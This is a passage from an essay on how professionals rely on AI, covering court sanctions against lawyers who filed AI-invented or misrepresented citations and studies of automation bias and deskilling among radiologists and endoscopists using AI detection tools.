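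Courts also disagree about how much to expect of a reviewer. Judge Manasco sanctioned Cranford and Lunsford although neither knew that Reeves had used AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Leniency seems fair when a reviewer had no time to check, but it could also make it safer for reviewers to receive drafts late.

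### Whether sanctions teach lawyers where AI fails

After Mata, the software developer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. He called that hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Judge Manasco similarly wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite".

That argument is weaker than it looks, because it has no comparison with what would have happened without sanctions. Many lawyers may have read about Mata and checked their citations ever since, and no database would include them. But the continuing cases show that publicity has not been enough, even for lawyers who heard the warnings. Reeves knew his firm's policy, and Sullivan & Cromwell's training repeatedly described this risk, so another news story would have told these lawyers little. A filing system that rejects any brief without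 a copy of each cited case attached might have done more, because it does not depend on lawyers remembering the warning.

Courts have not really tested whether harsher sanctions work better, either. Nine of the 18 lawyers' cases in the May sample recorded a monetary penalty, and the median was $2,500. Most of the fines Judge Manasco reviewed ten months earlier were between $500 and $5,000. Some courts have gone further. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge barred a lawyer from a Massachusetts case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

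Any effect of Judge Manasco's order might be easiest to see in her own district. In March 2026, eight months after the order, the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama dealt with a lawyer who had cited made-up quotations from ChatGPT and another AI tool (*State National v. Dimon Treadwell*, 2026). In April the court admonished a lawyer over a false quotation in a case involving the state's prison department, according to Charlotin's database. So the order did not end the problem there, but two cases can't show whether it reduced it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the district with similar ones and measure how much lawyers in each use AI.

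There is also a case for lighter penalties. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, argue that courts should distinguish reckless misconduct from honest mistakes, and note that invented citations typically do little substantive harm. Johnson v. Dunn partly supports the second point. The motions described the law correctly, but Johnson's lawyers and the court still had to spend time on the false citations. Harsh treatment of honest mistakes might also discourage lawyers from reporting their own, when they should have more to gain from telling the judge than from staying quiet.

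### Real cases that do not support the argument

Checking that a case exists won't catch every false citation, though that is probably the lesson many lawyers have taken from these stories of ChatGPT inventing cases. Three of the five false citations at Butler Snow used the names of real cases. For instance, ChatGPT cited United States v. Baker on the right to gather evidence, but the real case is an appeal about a criminal sentence. Somebody who searched only for the name might have accepted the citation.

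*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases the simplest failure. A real citation supports a claim only if the decision says what the lawyer claims, comes from a court whose rulings matter to the case at hand, and still applied on the relevant date. For example, an AI might quote a dissenting judge accurately but present the passage as the court's ruling. A quick check of the citation and quotation would miss the error.

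The database suggests that courts rarely catch a misrepresented authority unless the filing also contains something invented. Of the 50 newest entries in May, 15 involved misrepresented authorities, real or supposed, and 13 of those also involved something invented. A likely reason is that judges and opponents start reading closely once they have found a fake, and put an isolated misreading down to ordinary bad argument. If so, misreadings in filings without an invented case mostly go unrecorded. AI tools may also tend to make both mistakes together.

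Switching from ChatGPT to a specialist product does not remove the problem. Four of the 18 lawyers' entries named the AI tools involved, and three of those named legal products from LexisNexis or CoCounsel. Lawyers may be more willing to name a product if they can claim they had good reason to trust it, so these counts are weak evidence of relative error rates. In October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Tools that search a database before answering should invent fewer cases, but they can still cite a real case for a claim it doesn't support.

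Checking that cited cases support a brief's argument takes much longer than checking that they exist. If a brief cites 20 cases, a paralegal can confirm in an hour that they exist, but a lawyer might need ten hours to read them all properly, at half an hour each. A firm that can't spare the time could have an experienced lawyer spend two hours on the four cases that the argument depends on most. Experience matters here because a junior may find the quoted sentence without seeing that the court was deciding a different question.

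A misread case can also cause a larger loss than an invented one. A judge who looks for an invented decision won't find it, but may follow a real one that the lawyer has described wrongly. Judges sometimes rely on invented cases too. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used invented and misrepresented decisions. If nobody notices a misreading, the lawyer may win the motion and conclude that the AI is good at legal research.

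## Radiologists and endoscopists

Radiologists interpret medical images such as mammograms, and endoscopists examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube. Both can now use AI that marks suspicious spots on a scan or on live video. Some of these doctors have practised for decades, and biopsies and later check-ups often show whether they were right, so these fields are useful for studying how well experience protects people from an AI's mistakes. Experience helps, but probably more against false alarms than against cancers the AI misses.

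### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

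| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital couldn't have used those cases to tell its experts from its beginners. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate a mammogram correctly, but they still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

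Everyone also rejected some correct suggestions. If the rates in the table held for all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have given a score of 70%.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, adds that the figures don't apply directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A hospital probably wouldn't keep a tool that was wrong on 30% of mammograms.

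### Missed cancers and false alarms

A University of Nottingham study published in July 2026 used a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final test set. On those 14, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

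In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something suspicious in a healthy breast. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI and 21% without it. The marks came with scores, and a low score may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers flagged a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did when the AI marked three areas with scores of 35% or less. Alternatively, readers may have flagged fewer areas in the second round, which would reduce both false alarms and cancers found. The study can't rule this out because everyone did the unaided round first.

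Eye tracking showed that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and for slightly less time at each. These differences of 4% to 6% seem too small to explain why detection fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless without a mark from the AI.

Experience seems to protect people better from false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of blood vessels in the brain, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the wrongly marked scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings. In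 the mammography experiment, too, inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than very experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high.

A false alarm directs an expert to one spot, where years of seeing harmless oddities are useful. When the AI misses something, the expert has to search the whole image, and the absence of a mark suggests there is nothing to find. If this explanation is right, experience helps less with the more harmful error, because a missed cancer can keep growing until the next examination, while a false alarm usually leads to more tests.

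AI can still help overall. *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate and spent more time looking at the areas that contained lesions.

Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. At the Nottingham rates, radiologists working alone would find about seven of those ten, and radiologists with AI would find about four. The AI therefore has to help them find more than three extra cancers among the other 90 to increase the total they find.

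These tools mark images, whereas a language model can argue for a diagnosis, which could make it harder to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern because fluent language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves, but the studies it covers did not test this directly. In Jones and colleagues' experiments on ordinary questions, people accepted a wrong answer far more often after a conversation with an AI than after seeing the claim alone.

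### Polish endoscopists with the AI switched off

Using AI may also affect how doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. They were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is

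adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies.

Late in 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the live video. They used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change.

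| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI arrived** | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| **Afterwards, AI off** | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| **Afterwards, AI on** | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

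The last row raises a problem for earlier research. Someone who saw only the later months would conclude that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the same doctors had a higher detection rate before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials exaggerated AI's benefits in this way, because doctors in the comparison group had become used to AI. In a commentary for other specialists (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*), Zhou (2025) replies that this claim is hard to support without checking who did the unaided colonoscopies in each trial.

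The before-and-after design also allows other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths. Inspection times would help to settle this, but the researchers did not have them.

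The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas were more than twice as common in patients over 60 as in younger ones. The drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age, but they used only two age groups. The later period had a higher share of men, which should have raised detection. Chance may also have contributed to the drop, since the two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. A comparison group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped with most of these problems.

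It is also unclear how much harm the drop did. The number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they are too rare for the study to rule out a modest loss. The researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. An endoscopist who is used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less carefully when the AI is off. That habit might fade soon after the AI is removed, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover. Forgetting a skill may take much longer than three months. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a Nature news report (Lenharo, 2026), one researcher describes accountants who had used an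 automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through three periods, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

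| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced endoscopists** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven inexperienced endoscopists** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The study detected no improvement in the experienced doctors' performance with the AI and no decline afterwards. But it could have missed a real decline, because its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. It could also have missed a decline in finding small growths, because it counted only larger ones.

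The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. The researchers had hoped the improvement would last, but almost none of it remained in the last period once they adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The unadjusted figure of 36.3% makes the lasting gain look larger because three doctors who had started with below-average rates did very few colonoscopies in that period. Months of seeing what the AI marked had apparently not taught these doctors to find more on their own.

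Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the Polish ones because they tested doctors after removing the AI completely, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), complicates that explanation. It followed a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms, and detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved even when working without it, while those with lower rates stayed about the same. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI.

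*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter published in February 2026, found in the same data that doctors working without AI had detected more large adenomas than those using it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The two groups of patients were matched on recorded characteristics, but they may have differed in other ways that affect the risk of cancer.

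The evidence that experienced doctors lose lasting skill after a few months with AI is therefore weak. There is somewhat stronger evidence that they may search less well on days when they are used to having help, which would matter whenever the system fails. Anthropic's engineers have a broader worry, the "paradox of supervision", in which they lose the skills they need to check AI at all.

### Who reads first

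A department can decide when a doctor sees the AI's answer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes several ways of using AI in screening. The AI can assist a radiologist who is still deciding, replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, or sort mammograms by risk before radiologists read them. A doctor can also finish a reading alone and then look at the AI's answer.

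| Order | Effect on automation bias | What the doctor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| **AI first, or both together** | The AI can influence the whole search | Very little, because nobody knows what the doctor would have found alone |
| **Doctor first, then AI** | The AI can't influence the first answer, but may talk the doctor out of it | Which findings the doctor missed and which the AI missed, once the outcome is known |
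| **AI as a separate second reader** | Neither answer affects the other, but the person who settles disagreements may favour the AI | The same, if the department reports the results back to the doctor |

The Norwegian trainees may have learned so little because the AI marked growths before they had finished searching. When a box appears around a growth, a trainee doesn't find out whether she would have spotted it a second later or missed it. If she had finished her own search first, the box would have shown her any growth she had missed.

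Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends reading the images before seeing the AI's answer. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this the easiest available protection against being anchored by somebody else's answer. Researchers already use this order in experiments. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists read mammograms alone before reassessing them with AI.

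But reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer doesn't guarantee a careful reading. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. A radiologist who knows that the AI will check her work may hurry. Recording her first answer and later comparing it with the outcome would give her a reason to read carefully.

Reading first is also harder in colonoscopy, where the AI works on live video. A doctor could inspect each stretch of bowel twice, first without the AI and then with it, but that would lengthen an uncomfortable procedure. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review from July 2026, finds no consensus on the best way for doctors and AI to work together. The case for reading first comes mostly from what happens when people see the AI's answer early, and a trial that randomly assigned the order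 would be much better evidence.

Departments can also change what the AI displays. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Probabilities may help with false alarms but would help less with missed cancers, because a tool that marks nothing usually shows no number. The tool in the Nottingham study, for example, displayed only areas that scored at least 10 out of 100.

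### What biopsies and follow-up can teach

Doctors learn quickly about false alarms but slowly, if at all, about misses. A radiologist who sends a woman for a biopsy can usually find out whether she had cancer, whereas a consultant may never learn whether a client backed the right brand. Confirming that no cancer was missed takes longer. In the Nottingham study, the normal mammogram that six readers wrongly flagged counted as normal only after three years of follow-up. In colonoscopy, a pathologist examines only the growths that the doctor removes.

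Detection rates partly fill this gap. Nobody can tell which patients had an adenoma the doctor overlooked, but an endoscopist who finds adenomas in 15% of patients is almost certainly missing some if her colleagues find them in 30% of similar patients. The letter on the Japanese data warns against relying on this rate alone, since AI might raise it by finding tiny growths while doctors overlook larger ones. A department should therefore count large adenomas separately.

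A department needs four records for each case to show doctors where they and the AI go wrong: the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the eventual outcome. Suppose that 40 of a radiologist's patients turn out to have had cancer. She and the AI both marked 29 of the cancers, she alone marked three, the AI alone marked five, and both missed three. The AI looks slightly better, with 34 correct marks to her 32. But if she withdrew two of the three marks that only she had made after seeing that the AI disagreed, she learns that she should defend her own findings more often. If the department had recorded only final decisions, it would have counted those two cancers as ordinary misses.

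Pesapane proposes a simpler version, in which the doctor writes one line whenever her judgment or the AI's output overrides the other. After a year, he says, the notes show where the tool fails in that department. They would take little effort to keep, but they would omit every cancer that both the AI and the doctor missed. To find those, someone has to check the earlier images of patients whose cancers appear later.

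Individual doctors also see too few errors to learn much from their own cases. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will see only three cancers that the AI missed. If an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI was introduced, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance without roughly 800 colonoscopies from before and 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. Colleagues can pool their results to learn about the AI, but the pooled results won't show which of them defer to it too much.

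A set of old cases with known outcomes could show that. The department would include plenty of cancers the AI had missed, ask each doctor to read the images with and without it, and then tell them how their results compared. This is close to what the Nottingham researchers did, and would take an afternoon or two instead of several years. Doctors might read more carefully in a test than on a busy day, so a good score would be less informative than a bad one.

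Hospitals already give doctors some feedback of this kind. Zhou says Stanford's colonoscopy programme reports each endoscopist's detection rates and inspection times and tries to help those with low rates. She gives no figures on whether they improve, and the reports cover the doctor's performance, not the AI's errors. Collecting the data may become easier with a system that assesses the procedure from video, which Northwestern University announced in *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026). The editorial on the Japanese study suggests that doctors with low detection rates may need structured feedback to benefit from AI at all.

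Stanford also used its own results to decide whether to use AI. In a three-month trial, its endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when they used AI and 41.8% when they did not. Chance could easily produce this difference, and the unit did not keep the system. Other hospitals might get different results with the same tool, especially if many of their doctors are inexperienced.

Hospitals that keep using AI need to keep measuring what doctors find without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the Polish study, recommends tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular periods with the AI switched off. These periods would keep doctors in practice and provide the unaided results. Nobody has yet shown that they prevent a decline in skill.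 Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".
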